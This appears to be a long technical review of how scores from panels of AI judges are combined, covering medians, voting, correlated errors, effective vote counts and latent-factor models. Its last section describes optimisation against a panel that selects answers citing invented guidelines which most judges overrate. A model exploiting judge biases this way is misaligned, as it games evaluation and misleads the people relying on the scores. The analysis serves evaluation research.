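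The product method of Sun and colleagues does not carry over to a panel of judges. It works for genetic variants because variants are inputs. Each person inherits a random combination of them, and researchers then measure how body weight and blood pressure respond to each combination. Judges' scores are separate readings of the same item. Approval from two judges does not make an answer better, so there is no response to the combination of scores, and no separate exposure and outcome from which to form a ratio.

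The method also requires independent instruments, and good judges cannot be independent because they all respond to quality. Suppose half the items are good and two judges are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of the items. Sun and colleagues can reweight correlated instruments to make them independent, but here that would put half the total weight on the 18% of items where the judges disagree, and one judge is wrong on each of those items.

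If the analyst subtracts each judge's average and then multiplies two judges' scores, the mean of the products is the judges' covariance, which reflects how much quality varies plus any errors they share. But subtracting the averages also removes the fixed biases, so the products contain no information about the true level of quality. The method of Zhao and colleagues relies on patterns of this kind, which don't show which hidden factor is quality or which direction is better.

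An evaluator can experiment by randomly lengthening answers or changing the order in which judges see them. This measures how strongly each judge responds to length or position, which helps identify judges with those biases. The assumption about k is still needed, because a judge may pass every such test and still have a bias that nobody tested for. With instruments, the product method can give a single estimate even at k = 1. But a panel with only one trusted judge out of seven can approve safely only by unanimous vote, and its list of possible scores may include all seven judges' scores.

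## How have median and voting rules performed on real panels of judges?

Robust rules have protected panels well against occasional wild scores, but much less against a bias that most judges share. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that checked panels against reference scores or human labels. Acharya and colleagues corrupted the scores of real judges and compared the mean with two kinds of median. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured how far the leanings of different models cancel out. Jain and colleagues tested voting rules on judges that approve too readily.

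### The geometric median

When judges score several qualities, an analyst can take the median score for each quality separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median from the previous section, which minimises the total distance to the judges' scores. The two medians are the same when there is only one quality to score.

Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.5 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two sound judges give it (2, 3) and (3, 2), and a judge that inflates all its scores gives it (4, 4). The mean is (3, 3), and so is the coordinate-wise median, because the scores for each quality are 2, 3 and 4. The geometric median is about (2.79, 2.79), which is a little over half as far from the deserved scores. If a software error changed the third judge's scores to (100, 100), the mean would rise to (35, 35), but neither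 median would change.

No simple formula gives the geometric median, so a computer finds it by repeated averaging, a method known as the Weiszfeld iteration. It starts from the mean and gives each judge a weight of one divided by the distance between that judge's scores and the current estimate. The weighted average becomes the new estimate z:

z = Σ<sub>j</sub> (s<sub>j</sub>/‖z<sub>old</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>‖) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/‖z<sub>old</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>‖),

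where s<sub>j</sub> is judge j's list of scores and the double bars mean distance. In the example, the estimate for each quality goes from 3 to 2.89 to 2.83 and settles at 2.79, as the flattering judge loses weight. For a panel of normal size this takes microseconds.

### Adding faults to real scores

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. These judges scored answers from three benchmarks. In HelpSteer 2, trained people had rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. In HelpSteer 3, people had compared pairs of answers, which gives a single preference score from −4 to 4. In UltraFeedback, the reference scores came from GPT-4, so "error" there means disagreement with another AI model.

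The researchers formed four panels of three judges each. They then randomly replaced individual judges' scores with four kinds of faulty scores, at rates from 10% to 50%.

| Fault | What replaces a judge's scores | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every quality, as after a malformed reply | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
| Inverted | The reference scores mirrored, so that 1 out of 4 becomes 3 | Errors within 0.3 points of each other |
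| Cross-dimensional | The top or bottom score for each quality, at random | Smaller error at every rate |
| Heavy-tailed | The reference scores plus 10, plus a random amount without limit | Error smaller by a factor of up to about 540 |

The cross-dimensional faults give the most useful comparison. On HelpSteer 2, with 30% of scores corrupted, a panel of three judges totalling 38 billion parameters had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% lower than the error of about 1.45 with the mean. The coordinate-wise median also did worse than the geometric median on these faults, though it did about as well on the others.

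The same panel beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters and an error of 1.55. But the researchers had also corrupted 30% of the large judge's scores, and a single judge has no other scores to offset the bad ones. The result shows the value of having more than one judge when any of them may fail, but not that three small judges outperform a large one that is working properly.

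The mean and the geometric median performed almost the same when faulty judges returned zeros or inverted scores. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to such faults leaving the mean roughly where it was, but zeros lower the mean. A more likely explanation is that a panel of three often has a faulty majority. If each score has a 30% chance of being faulty, at least two of the three are faulty on 22% of items. When two judges return zeros and the third is correct, the geometric median is zero, while the mean is a third of the correct score. If the correct score is 3 and the judges' only faults are zeros, the root-mean-square error at this rate would be 1.2 for the mean and 1.4 for the median. At a 10% rate, it would be 0.6 for the mean and 0.5 for the median.

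Two cross-dimensional faults rarely produce the same scores, because each is a random mix of top and bottom scores. So even when two of the three judges have such faults, they seldom form a false cluster. These faults resemble the scattered invalid instruments in set B, while zeros resemble the invalid instruments in set C, which agree with each other.

Without added faults, the geometric median was nearly as accurate as the mean. Its error was at most 6.4% larger, and the median difference across all the tests was 0.9%. As a control, the researchers replaced judges' scores with the reference scores plus random noise (standard deviation 0.8). The mean did slightly better than both medians, as theory predicts for unbiased noise. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores rose, so the judges' own errors must have been worse than the noise.

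### How realistic are these faults?

The heavy-tailed result is the most striking but the least informative. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% of scores corrupted, the error was about 4,951 points for the mean and about 9.2 for the geometric median. Scores run from 0 to 4, so two valid scores can differ by at most 4 points. The geometric median also broke down, because at this corruption rate two or more of the three judges are faulty on 35% of items.

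Rejecting scores outside the scale would remove almost all of this result. Given how the researchers generated the faults, each corrupted score has roughly a 5 to 8% chance of landing between 0 and 4, and all five scores from a corrupted judge would land there less than once in 100,000 times. After such a check, even the plain mean would use almost only uncorrupted scores, although about 6% of items would have no scores left. On HelpSteer 3, which has only one score per item, about a tenth of the corrupted scores would pass the check, but they would be on the scale and could no longer move the mean by thousands of points. Real judges did not produce faults like these. The scores that Acharya and colleagues collected for HelpSteer 2 all lay between −1 and 4.

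Zeros from malformed replies made up 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and none on UltraFeedback, averaged over the 13 judges. But the software that reads a reply can detect when it has failed to find a score, and record a missing value instead of a zero. The researchers dropped these failures when they measured performance without added faults. Robust rules are most useful against faults that look like valid scores, so the 19% gain is a better guide to their practical value than the factor of 540.

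The added faults also struck each judge independently, whereas real failures tend to coincide. Acharya and colleagues recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores, and found an average correlation between judges of 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the benchmark and the distance. Suppose each of three judges fails on 10% of items. If the failures are independent, two or more judges fail together on 2.8% of items. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 9% under a standard model of correlated failures (the beta-binomial), so the sound judges lose their majority about three times as often.

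The experiment also did not make any one judge permanently biased. Every judge on a panel was equally likely to fail on each item, so no panel had the fixed group of trusted judges that the "at least k of K" assumption describes. The original scores do contain lasting biases. On UltraFeedback, three Claude models scored answers for truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the GPT-4 reference, while several smaller open models scored them above it by similar amounts. (The Claude models were not on any of the panels.) The test without added faults is therefore the closest to the problem of biased judges, and in that test the mean was slightly more accurate than the geometric median. Acharya and colleagues say the most important next step is a large test on failures that occur naturally.

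### When judges lean in different directions

Averaging can work well against lasting biases if they point in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. They compared the results with human ratings, from 10 people per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Each model used three prompts and four rating scales, giving 120 versions of a judge per task. After conversion to a 1-to-7 scale, the average size of a judge's bias was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity.

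Combining three judges based on different models, which could also differ in prompt and scale, reduced the bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 27.9% and 18.6%. Varying only the prompt or only the scale generally helped less. For toxicity, mixing scales seemed to remove 25.2% of the bias, but this fell to 4.6% once the researchers excluded one problematic scale, which ran from −3 to 3.

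If judges' biases are independent and average out to zero, combining n judges should reduce the typical bias by 1 − 1/√n, which is 29% for two judges, 42% for three, 50% for four and 55% for five. If all the judges share the same bias, combining them doesn't reduce it at all. The observed reductions of 37% and 35% are close to what independent biases would give, probably because each model had its own tendency to rate too high or too low, which was usually the same for both tasks.

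Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested groups of two to five judges. Adding a second judge helped most, and judges beyond the third added little. The gains were small in absolute terms, since removing 37% of a 0.07-point bias improves a rating by less than 0.03 points.

A majority vote can balance opposite leanings in the same way. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* differ widely in strictness, and voting prevents the strictest or most lenient judge from deciding the result alone. But voting cannot show that the middle judge is right.

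On real panels, the choice between mean and median can matter even when nobody has added faults. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models conduct legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores and compares it with the mean on 168,383 sets of scores. When two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, for example, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. Switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on the two qualities that call for the most professional judgement. Two of the benchmark's main results would have moved by about 0.04 on average. This comparison measures how much the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is closer to the truth.

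### When most judges lean the same way

Voting is least useful when most of the judges make the same kind of mistake. For example, most of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested approved nearly all the feedback on students' programs, valid or not. Suppose each judge rejected exactly 25% of invalid feedback, independently of the others. A typical piece of invalid feedback would then get three or four objections. The majority rule approves feedback that gets at least eight approvals, so it takes seven objections to block it. The vote would therefore block only 4% of invalid feedback, compared with 25% for a single judge.

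The real majority vote did better, at 19.2%. The judges' verdicts were not independent, and some mistakes were obvious enough for many judges to notice.

The veto by any four judges, one of the approval thresholds from the previous section, caught more (30.9%) because it gives objections more weight than approvals. These judges rarely object to valid feedback, so four objections are strong evidence of a mistake, even when ten judges approve.

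No veto rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because about 26% of it got past all 14 judges. Letting a single judge block feedback would have caught most of the rest, but it could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback, since all 14 judges agreed in approving only about 58% of it.

The researchers also used the panel to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They had human labels for six models and measured the largest error across those models.

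| Method | Use of human labels | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original replies | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, repaired replies | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, repaired replies | To choose the number four | 2.8 |
| Statistical model without labels | None | 15.8 |
| Statistical model with labels for five models | To measure the judges' error rates | 1.2 (average, see below) |

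Much of the improvement in the majority vote came from recovering missing verdicts. At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because the judges' replies did not match the required format. The majority rule needs eight approvals, so every missing verdict counted against the feedback. Repairing the replies cut the missing share to 3.5% and lowered the largest error by ten points. Missing verdicts hardly affected the veto, because it counts only objections.

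The statistical model uses the formula from the previous section, which gives a judge's approval rate in terms of the true share of valid feedback and the judge's two error rates. With 14 judges and 14 models, there are 196 approval rates and only 42 unknowns, but the approval rates still don't determine the unknowns. Shifting or stretching all the models' true shares together leaves every approval rate unchanged if the judges' error rates change to compensate. Without labels, the method therefore could not distinguish generous judges from good feedback, and its largest error was 15.8 points.

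Human labels solve this problem because they show directly how often each judge approves valid and invalid feedback. Labels for a single model were enough to match the veto, and labels for more models improved the estimates further. But the final figure of 1.2 points is not quite comparable with the veto's 2.8. Using five models for calibration left only one for testing, so 1.2 is an average over six such tests, whereas 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The veto's figure is also optimistic, because the researchers chose the number four using labels for the same models. Labelling the output of five models, about 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback each, took around 200 hours.

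These judges date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may be better at spotting mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that their ten models were 96.5% accurate when checking answers to very difficult exam questions. But each judge was given the correct answer, which makes the task much easier. They also accepted a verdict as true whenever at least 90% of the judge versions agreed on it, which settled 553 of the 600 items. Any mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore have counted as correct. Of the errors this method could detect, 68% were wrong approvals, ranging from 41% to 97% across models.

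A veto also helps only if the judges lean towards approval. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found the opposite problem in a panel of seven judges that checked computer code. When a vote was close enough for one judge to decide it, the panel wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs, compared with 7.5% otherwise. The paper attributes this partly to the panel having more strict, inaccurate judges than lenient ones. Giving a minority of these judges a veto would have caused even more wrong rejections.

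Judges can also share mistakes that have nothing to do with being too strict or too lenient. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied fact-checking judges that often call a claim true or false when the evidence conflicts, even though they are allowed to answer "conflicting". On one of two datasets, a majority vote of three judges made this mistake more often than a single judge did. Xu suggests that voting may have reinforced a bias the judges shared.

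The case for medians and majority votes is therefore strong when faults are sporadic and affect only a minority of judges on any one item, but weak when most judges lean the same way. The votes alone do not reveal the direction of a shared lean, and the best corrections relied on human labels to find it. Panels face this problem more often when their judges' errors coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine judges carried about as much information as two, which suggests that judges' errors often coincide.

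## What happens when the biased judges make the same mistakes?

The plurality rule can work even when most judges are untrusted, but only if those judges disagree with one another. If enough of them share a bias, they form the largest cluster, like the three invalid instruments in set C, no matter how accurate the trusted judges are. The rule's reliability therefore depends on how often wrong judges agree, which several studies from 2026 measured.

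### How often wrong judges agree

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers, but shared mistakes weaken a vote in either case. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 87% is somewhat too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Some of the shared mistakes have a recognisable cause. For example, when the correct option was "none of the above" or "both", the models tended to pick a specific option that sounded plausible.

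A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to recover it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because if all 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

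The most detailed evidence on AI judges themselves comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Its nine judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common human label counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If they had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%).

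Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had made mistakes independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

These counts also show that the judges tended to choose the same label when they were wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and each had two wrong labels to choose from. They all picked the same one on 29 of those pairs. If they had chosen between the two at random, that would have happened on about one in 256. On those 29 pairs, no rule that selects from the judges' labels could have found the right one.

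Some pairs are hard for everyone, which makes errors coincide even if judges share no flaw. To test this explanation, the study shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation between two judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so this kind of difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation. Having the same developer also explains little, since the correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies.

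### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose the errors of K judges each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The average of the K errors then has variance

(1/K²)[Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ²] = σ²[1 + (K − 1)r]/K.

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges' separate errors, and the second from the K(K − 1) ways to pair one judge with another. The average of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

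n = K/(1 + (K − 1)r).

For nine judges with r = 0.39, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 9/4.12, or about 2.18. The table shows how little a larger panel would help.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.95 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.18 | 1.05 |
| 21 | 21 | 2.39 | 1.05 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.56 | 1.05 |

As K grows, n approaches 1/r. Each judge's own errors average out, and the shared part remains.

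The last column is realistic for a panel made by asking one model the same question several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested such panels on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because this judge was wrong more often than right, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. A formula that assumed independence was off by 7.8 percentage points in the median case when predicting panel accuracy, while one that included the correlation was off by 0.8. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than independence would predict.

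The effective number describes the variance of an average, so it applies only loosely to yes-or-no votes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit for votes directly. In their model, each judge has a hidden score for each item and errs when that score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve, and any two judges' scores have correlation ρ. If every judge is right with probability a, the error rate of the best possible rule approaches

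Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − a)/√ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For judges who are right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 12%. An unlimited panel would cut a single judge's error rate from 20% to 12%, and no further.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also found that better ways of combining the votes helped little. The study measured the gap between the accuracy of the actual vote and the accuracy independent judges would have reached, then tried to close it by weighting the judges by their estimated accuracy. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed 11% of the gap, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. A less stable method, which used the correlations to choose weights, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. These percentages understate how well the methods did, because the target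 is the accuracy of a hypothetical independent panel, which perhaps no method could reach with the real votes.

### Why the effective number of votes is not k

The number k counts judges whose systematic error is within a tolerance, while the effective number measures how much the judges repeat each other. Nine near-copies of one excellent judge have k = 9 and an effective number close to 1. If the tolerance is one point, nine judges who each score every answer two points too high, with independent noise, have k = 0. Their effective number is still 9, because a constant bias doesn't affect correlations.

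The effective number and the vote's accuracy also vary separately in real panels. Across the four datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 while the vote's accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. The dataset with the highest accuracy had the lowest effective number.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, with three prompts each, whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the color is silver". The 21 resulting judges had an error correlation of 0.36, which gives 2.6 effective votes. Yet their majority vote agreed with the reference labels on 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

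The comparison favours the vote, because the researchers accepted a label without review whenever the vote matched the label their software had generated, as it did for 89% of the products. An expert who checked 400 of these cases overturned 12, and correcting for such errors lowers the vote's accuracy to about 93%. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous cases among the 400. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, which is still much better than 9.1%. The task probably explains much of the difference, since a product description is usually enough to answer the question, while people often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another.

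Even for a fixed error rate, the effective number does not determine how well a vote works. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts, each is wrong on 20% of items, and any two are wrong together on 10%. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.375, and the effective number is 1.7. Both columns of the table meet these conditions.

| Share of items | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
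| No judge wrong | 70% | 60% |
| One judge wrong | 0% | 30% |
| Two judges wrong | 30% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 10% |
| **Majority vote right** | **70%** | **90%** |

In case A, the vote is worse than a single judge, and in case B it is better. In case A, the odd one out is always right, so a rule that followed the minority whenever the judges split would never make a mistake. In case B, the same rule would be right only 60% of the time. The analyst cannot tell the cases apart from the votes. In both, the judges are unanimous on 70% of items, and each judge is the odd one out on 10%. (If half the items deserve a yes in each case, the numbers of yes and no votes match too.)

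Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. In a test on 330 mathematics problems that 67 models from 21 providers had all attempted, every model was wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%. Two standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above both predictions. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was absent for pairs of models and grew with the size of the pool, as it would if some problems cause every model to fail.

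This all-wrong rate is directly relevant to k. On those 17 problems, even the assumption that at least one of 67 models is right was false, and estimates of how often that would happen from the pairwise correlations were too low.

Whether all models get a question wrong depends heavily on its format. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 tested models got wrong. When he removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. Yes-or-no verdicts also allow lucky guesses, so a large panel will seldom be unanimously wrong, but one lucky guess does not change a wrong majority verdict.

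To compute the correlation r, an analyst must know when each judge was wrong, and the reference labels may themselves contain mistakes. Afrin and Shihab show that when scores are compared with an imperfect anchor, the anchor's error enters every judge's measured error and looks exactly like a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose nine judges have independent errors with variance 1, and the anchor has independent errors with variance 0.5. The measured correlation is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, and the formula gives 2.5 effective votes for a panel that has nine. A second anchor whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's can remove this distortion.

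Doubtful labels probably explain little of the result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67.

### An error that every judge shares

If all the judges share an error, their scores do not reveal it. This follows from the proof by Afrin and Shihab described earlier, in which adding any amount to an answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. The amount can differ between answers, so the scores do not even show which of two answers is better.

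Suppose every judge gives a long answer a 7 and a short one a 6. The scores may be correct, or the long answer may deserve a 6 and the short one a 7, with every judge adding a point for length and subtracting one for brevity. The two explanations rank the answers in opposite orders, and adding judges that score the same way would not help us tell which is correct.

Disagreement among the judges gives no warning. Split judge j's error on item i into a part c<sub>i</sub> that all the judges share and a part u<sub>ij</sub> that belongs to judge j alone. If these parts are independent, the panel's average has error variance

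Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

while the expected spread of the scores around that average is

Var(u)(K − 1)/K,

which does not involve c at all. Take nine judges whose own errors have variance 1. The spread is 0.89 whether or not they share an error. The error variance of their average is 0.11 if they share none, and 1.11 if the shared part also has variance 1. A tenfold difference in the panel's reliability leaves its disagreement unchanged.

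The systematic fault described earlier has an exact counterpart in instrumental variables, where it adds the same bias c to every ratio. This happens when each instrument's forbidden effect is the same multiple of its strength, so that π<sub>j</sub> = cγ<sub>j</sub>. The data are then identical to what valid instruments would produce if the true effect were β + c. For example, every variant might raise body weight by increasing appetite, and people who ate more might also take in proportionally more salt. If weight truly raised blood pressure by 0.6 mm Hg per unit and the extra salt added 0.3, every variant would give an estimate of 0.9. MR-Egger fails here too, because it requires the forbidden effects to be unrelated to the variants' strength.

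The problem is worse for judges in that a panel leaves a separate unknown shift for every answer, while the instruments leave only one, c. If the analyst wants just an average over many answers, the two problems are alike, because only the average shift matters.

An assumption about k limits how large such a shift can be, but, as before, the scores cannot confirm the assumption.

### Can a model of the errors help?

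Some methods try to estimate the judges' errors from their votes instead of assuming a value for k. The classic example is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. It gives each item a hidden true label and each judge two fixed rates, the share of good items it approves (v<sup>+</sup>) and the share of bad items it rejects (v<sup>−</sup>). It also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently, given an item's true label.

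The method needs no human labels. It usually starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and calculates each judge's two rates on that basis. It then uses the rates to work out how likely each item is to be good, recalculates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Each judge's vote ends up with the weight

w<sub>j</sub> = log[v<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup>v<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup>/((1 − v<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup>)(1 − v<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup>))].

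A judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item has a weight of 4.4. A judge that is right 60% of the time on both has a weight of 0.8, so it takes six of them to outvote the better judge. The weight is zero if v<sup>+</sup> + v<sup>−</sup> = 1, when the judge does no better than chance, and negative if the sum is lower.

The votes alone don't determine which of the model's two labels is "good" and which is "bad". If the labels are swapped throughout and the judges' rates change to match, the model fits exactly as well, but every judge who beat chance now does worse than chance. The usual way to choose between the two versions is to assume that most judges beat chance, and starting from the majority vote has much the same effect. This is a less demanding majority rule, since a judge only has to be right more than half the time, and 55% is enough.

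That assumption settles which label means "good", but it does not ensure that the labels are about quality. Suppose half of all answers are long, and that 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones are good. The judges look only at length, and each independently approves 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones. Each judge is right about quality 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so they all beat chance. But their votes are independent given length, so Dawid and Skene's model fits them perfectly with length as the hidden label, and estimates that each judge is 90% accurate. With enough judges, the model gives every verdict a probability close to 1, but only 70% of the verdicts are right.

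Results on real panels are mixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the model lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on the main dataset and raised it slightly on another. Zhao and colleagues found that it beat a majority vote at detecting toxic comments (73.5% against 69.1%) but did much worse than the vote at choosing the better of two answers in one dataset (55.1% against 70.1%).

### Separating quality from other hidden factors

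CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, allows for hidden causes other than quality. For numerical scores, it starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, which shows how closely two judges' scores are related after accounting for all the other judges' scores. It splits this matrix into two parts. One contains a few direct links between particular judges, such as two that are near-copies of each other. The other captures hidden factors that influence many judges at once and how strongly each judge responds to each factor. By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges by their response to it.

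The proof that CARE can recover the factors relies on a demanding condition: the judges' responses to different factors must follow unrelated (orthogonal) patterns. If all judges respond equally to quality and have equally noisy scores, their responses to length must add up to zero, so some judges must score long answers higher and others must score them lower. In that case, a plain average already cancels the effect of length. CARE can do better than averaging when judges differ in how well they detect quality. If length influences every judge in the same proportion as quality does, the two merge into one factor and cannot be separated using the covariances. Small departures from the condition cause only small errors.

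Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small models as judges. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction they report is 26.8% relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numbers. Relative to the plain average on the same dataset, the reduction was 9%. On reviews of scientific papers, one of the factors that CARE separated from quality had a correlation of 0.49 with text length, so CARE seems to pick up real biases.

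For yes-or-no labels and preferences, CARE has a second version that divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and measures how the groups' verdicts vary together. This version beat all seven rival methods on five of six datasets. The first version did so on only two, and on one set of preferences it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

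The assumption that the strongest factor is quality is stronger than the assumption that most judges beat chance. In the example where the judges looked only at length, the strongest factor would be length. Zhao and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest two alternatives: choosing the factor that influences the judges most evenly, which would still be length in the example, or using a small set of items with human ratings.

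### Modelling the links between judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add direct links between judges to a model like Dawid and Skene's. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives each pair of judges a number that is positive if they tend to approve the same items and negative if they tend not to. Write J<sub>j</sub> = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The evidence for a yes, on a logarithmic scale, is then

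b<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>J<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>j<k</sub> b<sub>jk</sub>J<sub>j</sub>J<sub>k</sub>,

where b<sub>0</sub> is a constant, a<sub>j</sub> is the weight of judge j's vote, and b<sub>jk</sub> adjusts for judges j and k both voting yes. (Here k labels a judge and is not the number trusted.) If the links are the same for good and bad items, the last sum disappears and the rule is a weighted vote, with weights that take the links into account. If the links differ, agreement between two judges is itself a clue.

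The researchers estimated all the parameters from votes, using the same kind of iterative procedure as Dawid and Skene. The table shows each rule's accuracy for a panel of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The weighted vote assumes that the judges make mistakes independently of one another.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising, same links | Ising, links depend on label |
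|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a passage relevant to a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains of 7 to 8 points over the weighted vote suggest that correlated votes can contain more usable information than the effective number implies. In a later version with a larger panel, Balasubramanian and colleagues again found gains of 6 to 10 points, although the simpler Ising model did slightly better than the fuller one on summaries. They do not compare either model with the best single judge, and the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did not beat its best single judge.

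The more flexible model also needs more judges and more data. With four judges, it has 21 unknowns, but the votes provide only 15 independent frequencies, too few to determine the unknowns. With six judges, it has 43 unknowns and the votes provide 63 frequencies.

A three-judge example in the paper shows how much links between the judges' errors can matter. The first judge votes no and the other two vote yes. A rule that uses every judge's true error rates but assumes the errors are independent gives a 97% chance that yes is correct. The actual chance is 4%, because the judges almost never split this way when the correct answer is yes.

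But in this example, two of the three judges do worse than chance. The third judge votes yes on 98% of items that deserve a no and only 25% of items that deserve a yes. The calculation works because the error rates are given. An analyst who had only the votes could fit the same model with all labels reversed, and would choose that reversed version if they assumed that most judges beat chance.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a weak hidden factor influencing several judges looks almost the same as a set of direct links between them. The true label is also a hidden factor that influences several judges, so a model with flexible links can attribute much the same agreement either to the judges recognising the right answer or to their sharing a mistake. The model's result depends partly on its starting point and settings. The researchers report tuning such settings by hand for the best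 performance, which an analyst without labels could not do.

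## Does the count of trusted judges hold when a model is optimised to please the panel?

The number of trusted judges, k, can fall once developers use the panel's scores to select or train a model. Selection favours high-scoring answers, whether they are good or the judges overrate them. This changes the answers the judges see, and each judge is trusted only on a stated kind of item, so a judge can lose that trust without changing at all. Using a genetic variant as an instrument doesn't make it invalid in this way, because it affects weight and blood pressure the same however many researchers analyse it.

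Suppose five of seven judges are trusted on ordinary answers. Three of those five, along with the two untrusted judges, greatly overrate any answer that cites an invented official guideline, and 1 in 200 of the model's answers cites one. The number of trusted judges, k, then falls from 5 to 2 on these answers. An evaluator who scores one answer per question will rarely see such an answer. A developer who generates 16 answers per question and keeps the one with the highest score will have at least one among the 16 for 8% of questions. With 500 answers per question, the figure is 92%.

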